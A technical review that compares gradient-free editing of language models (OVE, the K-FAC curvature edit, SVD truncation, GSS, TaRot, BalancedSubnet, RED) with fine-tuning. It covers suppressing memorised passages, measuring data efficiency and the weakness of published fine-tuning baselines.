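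| Llama2-7B | 12.8% | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% |

OVE-MA did badly on the two small models. The formula suggests this is because their average $c_t$ is below 4.8 per cent, the level needed for an edited neuron to stop supporting the token. Other small models probably have the same weakness, since smaller models usually have fewer dimensions but a similar vocabulary. Aiming for an even larger reversal might help, but it could do more damage elsewhere.

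REVS's lead on Llama2-7B is less impressive because an edit for a single passage multiplied the model's perplexity by about 2.4 on average, while OVE-MA with 20 updates left it almost unchanged. Some of the REVS settings assume a larger vocabulary than Llama2's 32,000 tokens, but adjusted settings still raised perplexity by about 75 per cent. They also left 21 per cent of passages recoverable, more than OVE-MA did with 20 updates.

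### The K-FAC edit

OVE can suppress only passages that someone has already identified. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an edit that does not target particular passages. The edit deletes the parts of a weight matrix to which the model's loss on ordinary text is least sensitive.

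They measure this sensitivity by curvature, which describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Exact curvature is impractical to compute. One MLP matrix in a model with 7 billion parameters has about 45 million weights, and describing the curvature for every pair of them would take about two quadrillion numbers. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses two much smaller matrices instead:

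$$A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

Here $a$ is the weight matrix's input vector, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output vector. Merullo and colleagues averaged both over about 20 million tokens.

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared size of the inputs along one of them. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output directions, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes along them. Any weight matrix $W$ is a sum of components that each connect one input direction to one output direction:

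$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j .$$

The curvature along a component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which is high if inputs often activate the component and its output strongly affects the loss. Starting with the highest curvature, the edit keeps just enough components to reach a chosen share of the total and deletes the rest. With $\lambda=(4,1)$ and $\mu=(3,1)$, for example, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60 per cent of the total, so at a threshold of 60 per cent the edit keeps only that component.

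This ranking ignores the size of each component. Deleting a component raises the loss by roughly $\tfrac12C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$, so deleting a large one in a flat direction can raise the loss more than deleting a small one in a curved direction. The edit can do more damage than expected from the curvature values alone.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Deleting low-curvature components can suppress memorisation, even though earlier research linked memorisation to high curvature. Curvature is high for a single memorised passage because exact recall depends on particular weights, and a small change to them sharply raises the loss on that passage. But K-FAC averages curvature over many texts, and most texts don't rely on those weights, so the average is low.

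Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages. Each relies on its own direction in the weights, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. All the passages also rely on one shared direction, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 1. Averaging over the passages reduces the curvature of each passage-specific direction to 0.1 but leaves the shared one at 1, so the directions that matter most for individual passages become the flattest.

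Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but this kind of curvature is never negative, so it can't cancel. Passages that occur often in the training data make up more of the average, so they should be diluted less and survive the edit better. In one example, the edited model still continued the opening of the US Constitution word for word.

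Measurements inside OLMo-2 7B support the account, although the separation is only partial. At layer 22, the flatter half of the input directions responded about 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the 10 per cent with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text. Both kinds of text activate both kinds of direction, so deleting the flat ones will also affect how the model handles text it hasn't memorised.

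### Singular value truncation and LASER

A simpler edit, singular value decomposition (SVD) truncation, deletes the weakest components of a weight matrix, using only the matrix itself. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which truncates selected matrices and finds the best matrix and cut-off by trial.

On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, truncation in a single layer raised GPT-J's accuracy from 13.3 to 24.1 per cent. Perplexity on its training data rose slightly, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0 depending on the matrix type. Most of the newly correct answers concerned facts that are rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model produced either a wrong answer of the right type or a common word such as "the". They conclude that these components add noise that can obscure a weakly learned fact.

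Deleting the weakest components in an SVD can make rare information easier to retrieve, so these components are not simply where a model stores it. Singular values measure only how strongly a matrix amplifies a direction, whereas K-FAC takes into account how often inputs point that way and whether the result affects the loss.

Image classifiers offer a clean test of the two edits because researchers can plant the memorised information. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on images of which 10 per cent had random labels, which it could only memorise. Both edits cut the share of these labels that the model reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The share of these images to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5 per cent to 66.5 per cent with K-FAC and 58.9 per cent with SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 per cent to 71.7 per cent with K-FAC and 67.8 per cent with SVD.

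### Recitation in OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues applied the K-FAC edit to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60 per cent of the curvature. They compared it with SVD truncation in layer 21 and with BalancedSubnet, the trained mask of Sakarvadia and colleagues. In the first test, the model had to continue 64-token prompts from memorised training passages with the correct 48 tokens. The second test used the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. None of the methods was trained or tuned on the test passages or the quotations.

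| Method | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Quotations recited at least 75% correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| SVD truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |

All three methods nearly eliminated exact recitation of the corpus passages, but BalancedSubnet left most of the quotations intact. Its mask was trained on other passages from the same corpus. Many of the published examples from that corpus are web boilerplate, such as lists of HTML tags, so the mask may have learned to disrupt that kind of text specifically. It often made the model repeat the word "measure" instead of continuing the passage, whereas after the K-FAC edit the model usually wrote a fluent alternative.

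The K-FAC edit and SVD truncation were clearly more effective than BalancedSubnet at suppressing recitation in general. But someone who wants to suppress only certain passages may prefer a model that can still quote Shakespeare, so BalancedSubnet's result on quotations is not necessarily a failure.

The evidence that using curvature works better than plain SVD is weaker. At 7 billion parameters, the K-FAC edit did slightly better on quotations, but SVD had slightly lower perplexity. The gap was wider in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the K-FAC edit reduced exact recitation of quotations to 27.7 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent for SVD truncation, with similar perplexity.

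Some of the remaining recitation probably doesn't depend on memory. One example prompt is a list of numbers that rise by ten, and the model continued the list after all three edits. Dentan and colleagues similarly distinguish between recalling a passage and guessing it from a pattern.

### The cost in facts and arithmetic

The K-FAC edit raised OLMo-2 7B's perplexity by 20 per cent, but its effect varied widely between abilities. The model kept 74 to 86 per cent of its original score on tests of recalled facts and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. It kept 93 to 99 per cent on tests where the prompt contained the relevant facts, and 95 to 106 per cent on logical reasoning. The table gives some of the individual scores.

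| Test | Main requirement | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | Finding facts in the prompt | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly reasoning | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

The damage can be narrow. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model plans the solution correctly but gets the final addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model correctly work out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both write the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then answers 260, while the edited one answers 220.

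The same weakness appears in tasks that Merullo and colleagues group with reasoning. In BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent on object counting, from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent on multi-step arithmetic, and from 70.8 to 62.4 per cent on Navigate, which requires adding up movements. These losses hardly show in the average over 27 tasks.

Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, but Merullo and colleagues' example of the improvement is unconvincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the edited model correctly answers "False", but it groups the terms in the wrong order and then evaluates one part incorrectly, and the two mistakes cancel out. Better reasoning may still explain the higher score, but this answer isn't evidence for it.

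Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. It dropped by 78 per cent relative to the original model on the names of companies' chief executives, but barely changed on countries' largest cities. This pattern is expected from averaging, since a fact that appears in many texts contributes more to the average curvature. LASER's improvement on rare facts is consistent with this, because LASER searches for the truncation that most improves accuracy on factual questions, whereas Merullo and colleagues chose their settings to suppress recitation.

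Arithmetic seems to depend especially on the components that the K-FAC edit deletes. The losses are unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the weights, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more yet kept 90 per cent of the GSM8K score. BalancedSubnet did more harm on other tasks, reducing accuracy from 84.0 to 66.4 per cent on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and from 13.6 to 0.4 per cent on sorting words.

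The reason is less clear. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised weights that the model doesn't use for most text. Their simplest arithmetic test can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs. A large model could memorise every sum. Testing longer numbers would be more informative because they have too many combinations to memorise.

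In either case, the edit separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, which doesn't cleanly separate memorisation from ability. A private address, an obscure fact and a precise calculation may all rely on directions that are seldom used in processing ordinary text. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* links the research to the hope of removing a model's knowledge while keeping a "cognitive core". The results support this for some kinds of logical reasoning, but the edited model also loses some arithmetic ability and can't reliably add 20, 80 and 160.

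Other researchers use flat directions to store new information instead. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) train a model by gradient descent but restrict the weight changes to directions of low K-FAC curvature, where they should barely affect existing abilities. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest this could be risky. If those directions also support arithmetic and rare facts, new training could damage both, and the average loss on ordinary text might barely change.

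## How data efficiency is measured

One method is more data-efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with fewer examples. Papers on gradient-free editing often use the term more loosely. TaRot needs few labelled examples, the K-FAC edit needs no list of passages to suppress, and OVE needs only the passage being suppressed, so each can seem data-efficient compared with fine-tuning. But these are different resources, and a method that needs little of one may need a lot of another.

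### Learning curves

Let $P_A(n)$ be the performance of method A on new test items after it has used $n$ examples, averaged over many random choices of those examples. Plotting this against $n$ gives a learning curve. The number of examples that A needs to reach a score $s$ is

$$n_A(s)=\min\{n: P_A(n)\ge s\},$$

and its advantage over method B at that score is $n_B(s)-n_A(s)$, the horizontal gap between the two curves.

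The accuracies in the next table are invented to show how this works.

| Examples | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing method | 66% | 70% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | 58% | 62% | 70% | 76% | 80% |

The editing method needs 20 examples to reach 70 per cent, and fine-tuning needs 40. If the points are joined by straight lines, the curves cross at about 56 examples. The editing method never scores above 73 per cent, so the number of examples each method needs can't be compared beyond that level. Which method is more data-efficient therefore depends on the range of scores, and a method that needs fewer examples in one range may be unable to reach another.

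Le Scao and Rush (2021) used this measure in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*. They compared two ways of fine-tuning a model for classification, one of which phrased the task as a prompt, and averaged the horizontal gap over the scores that both could reach:

$$\frac{1}{s_1-s_0}\int_{s_0}^{s_1}\big(n_B(s)-n_A(s)\big)\,ds .$$

For the invented curves, the average between 66 and 72 per cent is about 19 examples. Le Scao and Rush found that a prompt was often worth hundreds of labelled examples.

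A comparison at one training-set size can't show how many more examples fine-tuning would need to match an editing method. If a hypothetical editing method leads by 8 percentage points with 20 examples, fine-tuning might catch up with 5 more examples or 5,000. Singh and colleagues compare TaRot with fine-tuning in this way, on training sets of similar size, and publish no learning curve.

Data efficiency is harder to measure for suppressing recitation, because both how much the model still recites and how much damage the edit does matter. A learning curve requires holding one of them fixed. For instance, one could count the memorised passages a method needs to bring recitation below 10 per cent while raising perplexity by no more than 5 per cent.

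The papers on the K-FAC edit, OVE and GSS don't plot performance against the number of examples either. Robertson and colleagues come closer for activation steering, but their horizontal axis is the number of search trials, and they built every steering vector from the same 500 pairs of responses. Searching fewer layers reduced the number of trials by 5.5 on average, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.7 trials before the restriction and 8.0 after it. Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison of different calibration set sizes for correcting answer bias is closer to a learning curve.

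### What each method uses

The table separates the data that determine an edit from the data used to choose its settings, such as which layers to change. The figures for GSS come from a test on Pythia-2.8B, and those for BalancedSubnet come from the comparison with the K-FAC edit on OLMo-2 7B.

| Method | Data for the edit | Data for choosing settings | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaRot | 6 to 20 labelled examples per task | None described | 150 trials |
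| K-FAC edit | About 20 million tokens of unlabelled text | 500 memorised passages | One forward and backward pass over the text, plus the search for settings |
| OVE | One prefix and its continuation per request | 240 memorised passages | Forward passes to choose positions, then least squares |
| GSS | About 350 memorised sequences and a reference model | 1,024 ordinary sequences for the threshold | Passes through both models, with gradients collected once |
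| BalancedSubnet | 500 memorised passages and ordinary text | The same 500 passages | Gradient training of a mask |

These quantities don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. The K-FAC calculation uses 20 million tokens, or about 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens, compared with TaRot's 20 examples, but nobody has to annotate those sequences. The calculation doesn't use the true next token, because Merullo and colleagues draw the target from the model's own predictions. A developer with a large corpus and no annotators may find it easier to supply the data for the K-FAC edit than for TaRot.

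TaRot's count of 6 to 20 labelled examples may leave out some labels. During the search, each prompt contains up to six solved examples, and the few-shot tests use six. Singh and colleagues don't say whether these solved examples are among the 6 to 20. If they aren't, a few-shot result uses 12 to 26 labels.

For the generation tasks, the count of examples TaRot uses leaves out a larger number of labelled examples used to train the reward model. The reward model that scores TaRot's film reviews is a classifier already trained on thousands of labelled reviews. TaRot's user doesn't need to collect labels if a suitable classifier exists, but for a new kind of unwanted output somebody would have to.

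Robertson and colleagues use almost no human labels, so most of the resources go to running the models. A language model takes a written definition of a trait and writes five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. The model to be steered then answers each question under both instructions of every pair, which gives 1,000 responses for one steering vector.

### The cost of finding memorised passages

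OVE needs only a single passage if the user already has it. For example, a publisher who finds a model reciting an article can supply the prefix and continuation.

To find such passages, Hakimi and colleagues screened 10 million sentences of OLMo-7B's training data in two stages. They first gave the model the true preceding words at every position and checked whether it predicted the next token. This takes only one forward pass per sentence and produced 6,831 candidates. They then had the model generate each continuation from the prefix alone, and only 634 passed, or about one for every 15,800 sentences screened.

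Whether to count this search depends on the purpose. The experiment required it but an individual edit doesn't, so it doesn't contradict the claim that OVE works from one example. However, a developer who wants to stop a model from reciting anything private would have to do the search, and would still miss any passages the screening didn't catch. The K-FAC edit has an advantage in that situation because it also suppresses passages that nobody has found.

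OVE also has no learning curve in the usual sense. Hakimi and colleagues test each edit on the same passage that determines it, and a second passage isn't meant to improve suppression of the first. OVE's data efficiency is better described as the amount of data needed per request. The paper emphasises the small number of weight updates, but that number does not measure data efficiency.

### Validation data

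Researchers usually choose a method's settings by trying several on held-out examples, called validation data. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that few-shot learning research had ignored these examples when counting the data a method uses. A method that learns from 20 examples and chooses its settings on 500 more has used 520. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts and settings using only the few training examples, the results were barely better than choosing at random and much worse than choosing with a large validation set.

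If a setting has a true accuracy of 70 per cent, its score on 20 examples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points on 500. Twenty examples are therefore too few to reliably distinguish settings whose accuracy differs by 5 points.

The K-FAC edit is a clear case of hidden validation data. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by trying edits and measuring how much memorised text the model still recited, although they conclude that the edit "requires no forget set". The formula itself uses none, but the search used half of the 1,000 memorised passages they had collected, and they kept the other half for the final test. The search covered thresholds from 60 to 90 per cent of the curvature and some of the 5,488 possible combinations of up to three of the model's 32 layers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, they set aside another 525 passages.

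Merullo and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels in a footnote and hope that a better understanding will remove it. In their comparison, BalancedSubnet and the K-FAC edit both had the same 500 memorised examples. BalancedSubnet used them to train its mask, and the K-FAC edit used them to choose its settings. Choosing among a few settings gives much less opportunity to fit particular passages than training a mask over individual weights. It might also need far fewer than 500 passages, since a few dozen would be enough to tell an edit that leaves 5 per cent of recitation from one that leaves 50 per cent, but they didn't test smaller sets.

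OVE uses a single example, but its development also relied on earlier ones. Hakimi and colleagues chose the edit's strength on 140 memorised passages and refined it on 100 more. They then examined another 160 in exploratory work that influenced the method, so only 234 of the 634 test passages were not used to develop it.

The amount of data needed to search for settings matters less if the settings transfer, because one search can then serve thousands of later edits. OVE's settings transferred poorly to the two smaller models, so a user with a new model may have to collect a new validation set before editing any passages.

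GSS needs ordinary text that resembles the text the model will later process. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 10 per cent of positions in general web text exceeded it. The rate was 10.1 per cent on held-out web text, 12.7 per cent on chat instructions and 3.8 per cent on answers full of numbers. A gate calibrated on web text would therefore open least often on telephone and account numbers, which may be the most important text to suppress.

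In their test on invented personal records, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the first 400 problems of a mathematics test, then measured the damage by checking accuracy on the first 300 of those same problems. Because the threshold had been fitted to these problems, accuracy on new ones could be lower.

Singh and colleagues don't describe a validation set for TaRot. They chose to rotate the first half of the layers based on earlier research, so that choice required no labels. They don't explain why they chose 150 iterations or a 12-layer surrogate. They also wrote a custom prompt for each task where the model needed one to answer in the right format. Deciding which tasks needed one requires looking at some outputs, but not at labels.

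### Model runs and time

TaRot runs 150 trials. If each trial scores every example, that makes 900 evaluations with 6 examples and 3,000 with 20, but Singh and colleagues don't say whether each trial does. Each prompt also includes three solved examples on average, so each evaluation processes roughly four times as much text as the question alone.

Fine-tuning on the same data can take less computation. Ten epochs on 20 examples require 200 forward and 200 backward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total equals roughly 600 forward passes. TaRot's 3,000 would be five times as many. TaRot's small number of angles doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the model, although Singh and colleagues call the method "extremely data- and compute-efficient". TaRot does save memory, because it doesn't store the intermediate values that backpropagation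 requires.

Steering can require even more computation. In each search by Robertson and colleagues, the model writes 5,000 answers and a second model rates them all.

Published times are hard to compare because they cover different stages. Zhang and colleagues list 0.16 seconds for GSS on Pythia-2.8B and 2,069 seconds for BalancedSubnet. They describe this measure in one place as the time for the inference stage and in another as the time for the whole mitigation pipeline. The GSS time is probably too short to include running two models over hundreds of sequences and collecting gradients, whereas the BalancedSubnet time seems to include training. Their more modest claim, that GSS needs 10 to 100 times less computation than optimisation-based methods, is plausible because calibration goes through the data once. Testing it would require comparing calibration time with training time.

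Hakimi and colleagues report about 3,300 GPU-hours for OVE, but this covers the whole project, including failed runs and unpublished experiments, so it doesn't measure the compute needed for a single edit.

### Variation between draws

A result from one small set of examples may depend heavily on which examples were chosen. If the four AG News categories are equally common, a random draw of six articles will miss at least one category 62 per cent of the time. With 20 articles, the chance is about 1 per cent. A search that never sees a sports story isn't scored on recognising one, so two draws of six could lead to very different rotations. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the categories, and they report no repeated draws.

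Zhang and colleagues repeated one GSS experiment three times on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning the model on mathematics solutions and recalibrating the edit each time. The table gives the share of solutions the model reproduced and its accuracy on new problems.

| Run | Reproduced: unedited | GSS | Accuracy: unedited | GSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% | 24.6% | 59.3% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 13.8% | 59.7% | 35.0% |
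| 3 | 83.9% | 33.6% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

The unedited models are similar, but the edit left more than twice as much recitation in the third run as in the second. If the runs are treated as a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends from almost zero to nearly 50 per cent. Much of the variation is in how strongly the edit acted, since the run with the least recitation also lost the most accuracy. Reporting only the second run's recitation or only the third run's accuracy would make GSS look better than it is.

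These runs don't isolate the effect of the examples, because the fine-tuned model changed as well. A test on Pythia-2.8B comes closer, because Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed. They divided 505 memorised sequences at random three times, each time using 70 per cent to calculate the directions and the rest to test them. They published only the average over the three divisions, so the spread is unknown. In a separate check, they recalculated the directions from random subsets of the data. The probe direction hardly changed, with an average cosine of 0.999, while the steer direction averaged 0.943, or a turn of about 19 degrees. This suggests that detection needs less data than correction, although similar directions may not suppress memorised sequences equally well.

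Confidence intervals can also cover the wrong source of variation. Hakimi and colleagues report that the share of passages still recoverable was 7.6 percentage points lower after OVE-MA, with up to five updates, than after REVS, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 points. They obtained the interval by resampling the test passages, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing OVE's settings on one particular set of 240 passages.

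### Which claims the designs support

Singh and colleagues' design supports the claim that TaRot can raise task scores using at most 20 labelled examples for the search. It also roughly supports their comparison with few-shot prompting, since the number of labels both methods need is in the single or low double digits. It can't show how many examples TaRot saves compared with fine-tuning, or whether the result would hold for a different set of examples.

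The K-FAC edit can be computed from ordinary text alone once someone has chosen the layers and threshold, which is a narrower claim than needing "no forget set". OVE can work from one known passage if suitable settings exist for the model. GSS avoids training the model's weights, but it needs hundreds of memorised sequences in the tests on Pythia, so any advantage would have to be in computation.

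It would be feasible to measure a proper learning curve for TaRot. Researchers could fix all settings using other tasks, then run TaRot and fine-tuning on 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples, with ten random draws at each size. For TaRot, this would take about 230,000 evaluations per task and model, most of them a single forward pass on a short prompt. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 points across draws, the mean of ten draws would have a standard error of 1.6 points, small enough to detect a lead like the 8 points in the invented example.

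## How gradient-free editing compares with fine-tuning

Gradient-free edits beat fine-tuning in some published comparisons, but the fine-tuning in those comparisons was often weak. TaRot outscored fine-tuning on AG News in three models with training sets of similar size, but fine-tuning apparently made two of those models worse at the task. On the TinyMem test suite, where fine-tuning had thousands of ordinary sequences to train on, it stopped recitation as completely as GSS and usually did less damage.

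### The case against fine-tuning

Singh and colleagues object to fine-tuning partly because training takes a lot of compute and because a small set of task examples can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) adds the risk of overfitting. A model with 8 billion weights can fit 20 labelled examples in a vast number of ways, many of which fail on new examples. But TaRot can overfit too, since it fits 32,768 angles to the same 20 examples.

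Singh and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning only strengthens or weakens abilities a model already has. Jain, Kirk and Lubana studied this in small models trained on artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. The models usually learned a "wrapper", a minimal change on top of a capability that made it seem different. The original capability returned after a few gradient steps on a task that needed it.

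*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking, such as remembering which object a text has put in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model but relied on mostly the same internal components. The improvement came mainly from better handling of information about the correct entity's position.

Neither finding favours editing over fine-tuning. TaRot can't add abilities either, and weakening an association is what a developer wants when the goal is to suppress it. The work on entity tracking found large gains without a new mechanism, and TaRot is meant to achieve the same.

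The return of "wrapped" capabilities is a real weakness of fine-tuning, but edits can also weaken after further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited facts in GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama2, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated commonsense questions, which usually made the edits less successful.

### Stronger fine-tuning baselines

Papers on editing facts have long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) made it competitive with two changes. First, they trained the model only to produce "English" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", whereas ordinary fine-tuning would train it on every token of the sentence. Second, for each new fact, they added to the training data 15 copies of the sentence with random text in front and 20 other facts that the edit should leave unchanged.

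The table gives their results for 10,000 edits to GPT-J on two sets of factual questions, ZsRE and CounterFact. The edit score is the harmonic mean of success on the new facts, success on reworded prompts and correct answers about other facts. Fluency measures how varied the model's wording is, so a sharp drop indicates repetitive text.

| Method | ZsRE edit score | CounterFact edit score | Fluency on CounterFact |
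|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.8 | 52.8 | 626.1 |
| Training on the answer only | 58.3 | 54.3 | 563.6 |
| Same, with reworded prompts | 56.1 | 63.7 | 550.7 |
| Same, with other facts as well | 62.0 | 86.5 | 352.0 |
| Same, with Wikipedia text as well | not given | 84.8 | 609.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 | 619.9 |

Adding other facts raised the CounterFact score the most but made the model's text repetitive. Training on some ordinary Wikipedia text mostly fixed the repetition but slightly lowered the edit score.

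This version of fine-tuning used 360,000 training examples, or 36 per edit, and took at least two hours on eight GPUs. When Gangadhar and Stratos edited one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored higher on CounterFact (89.2 to 83.1), but fine-tuning scored higher on ZsRE (51.4 to 47.9).

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found another fault in earlier baselines. They trained the model on each fact until it had learned it before moving on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. After 1,000 edits in five groups, 51 per cent of the edits in the first group still worked, compared with 96 per cent in the last. When the researchers instead cycled through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, at least 97 per cent of the edits in every group worked.

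On Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised AdaLoRA's success rate on ZsRE from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. Another method, FT-L, stayed at zero, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its training on only the last token of each answer. Park and colleagues use FT-L as the fine-tuning baseline in their main comparison, so their results are poor evidence of what fine-tuning can do.

Yang and colleagues then used larger batches and restricted training to a single layer or matrix. After 3,000 edits with their method, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to 99.0 per cent of the ZsRE questions, compared with 64.5 per cent with AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, and 26.2 per cent with MEMIT. Their method lowered the model's average on general benchmarks from 57.3 to 57.0, while MEMIT lowered it to 25.7. The method was less reliable when irrelevant text preceded the question. On such prompts from CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B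 gave the new answer 11.8 per cent of the time when edited with their method, compared with 40.9 per cent with MEMIT.

The test favours fine-tuning in one respect, because fine-tuning goes through all 3,000 facts several times, whereas sequential editors process them as they arrive. Yang and colleagues also used 1,000 ZsRE facts to choose where to train, trying 160 locations in Llama-3-8B alone, which is far more validation data than a few-example method could have. *KLOD* (2026) raises the concern that fine-tuning methods focus on teaching the new answer and can let the probabilities of other outputs drift as edits accumulate.

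These results don't test gradient-free suppression directly, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use gradient descent to find their target vectors, and the experiments insert facts instead of suppressing associations. But AdaLoRA's improvement shows that a fine-tuning baseline can fail almost completely because of how researchers set it up.

### TaRot, fine-tuning and RED

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on AG News with about as many examples as they gave TaRot. They tested both methods on AG News and on two tasks absent from the training data, Navigate and Winowhy. The next table gives F1 scores, with the average for the two unseen tasks. The unedited scores come from the main zero-shot experiment.

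| Model | AG News: unedited | Fine-tuned | TaRot | Unseen tasks: unedited | Fine-tuned | TaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.691 | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.281 | 0.362 | 0.447 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.729 | 0.677 | 0.738 | 0.529 | 0.745 | 0.614 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.662 | 0.693 | 0.744 | 0.362 | 0.661 | 0.520 |

TaRot beat fine-tuning by 0.05 to 0.06 on AG News in all three models. On the unseen tasks, it beat fine-tuning only in Qwen2-1.5B and was well behind in the two larger models.

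Editing's lead over fine-tuning on AG News is weak evidence that it works better, because Singh and colleagues don't report their fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs or which weights they trained. If the unedited scores are comparable, fine-tuning made Qwen2-1.5B and Phi-3-mini worse at the task they were trained on. In that case, training Qwen2-1.5B for zero steps would have kept its score at 0.691, so better settings must exist.

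However, the scores may not be comparable. TaRot's 0.655 on Qwen2-1.5B is also below the unedited model's 0.691, and well below the 0.778 TaRot reached in the main experiment. Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference. A change of prompt could account for much of it, since rewording the instructions changed the unedited model's score by up to 0.091 in another of their tests.

Small choices in fine-tuning can matter nearly as much as TaRot's lead. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

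$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ has one column and $A$ has one row, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. One experiment trained BERT-base, a small older model, on 64 examples from AG News. Choosing the starting directions from the activations of all tokens, instead of one token per example, raised the average score by 3.15 points. TaRot outscored fine-tuning by 5 to 6 points.

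Fine-tuning's lead on the unseen tasks more likely came from teaching the models to reply with just a label, or from changing which labels they preferred, than from adding knowledge. Either change could raise F1 on Navigate and Winowhy. Singh and colleagues explain the lead partly by TaRot's inability to add knowledge, but the news articles used for fine-tuning contain nothing that would help a model follow a list of movements. TaRot also affected tasks other than news classification. It raised the average on the unseen tasks above the zero-shot baseline in every model, although Singh and colleagues write that it doesn't alter performance on other tasks.

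They also compared TaRot with RED (Representation Editing), which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn how to scale and shift its internal vectors:

$$h'=a\odot h+b.$$

The vector $a$ contains a factor for each number in $h$, and $b$ contains an offset for each. Singh and colleagues trained RED with at most 20 prompts. They used only Llama-3-8B because the published code didn't support their other models. RED averaged 0.715 over the four classification tasks, compared with 0.721 for TaRot and 0.591 for the unedited model.

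RED and TaRot have similar average scores but differ widely on individual tasks. RED raised the Navigate score from 0.155 to 0.957 and cut the Winowhy score from 0.568 to 0.236, while TaRot scored 0.464 on Navigate and 0.701 on Winowhy. RED's Navigate score is surprisingly high after at most 20 examples and needs to be replicated. Without Navigate, RED would average 0.635, below both the unedited model (0.737) and TaRot (0.806). The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether training with gradients is better or worse than TaRot's search at this sample size.

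### Fine-tuning on TinyMem

TinyMem allows a more direct test of suppression, because its small models have memorised passages that researchers planted in the training data. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried three kinds of fine-tuning, each for five passes through the data. "Clean" fine-tuning uses only corrected versions of the planted passages, "extra" uses only the ordinary data, and "both" combines the two sets.

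Zhang and colleagues later reran these tests alongside GSS. In the table, "original" marks Sakarvadia and colleagues' figures and "rerun" marks Zhang and colleagues'. Every method reduced recitation to zero, except that Extra left 5.17 per cent in the original test on backdoored number sequences.

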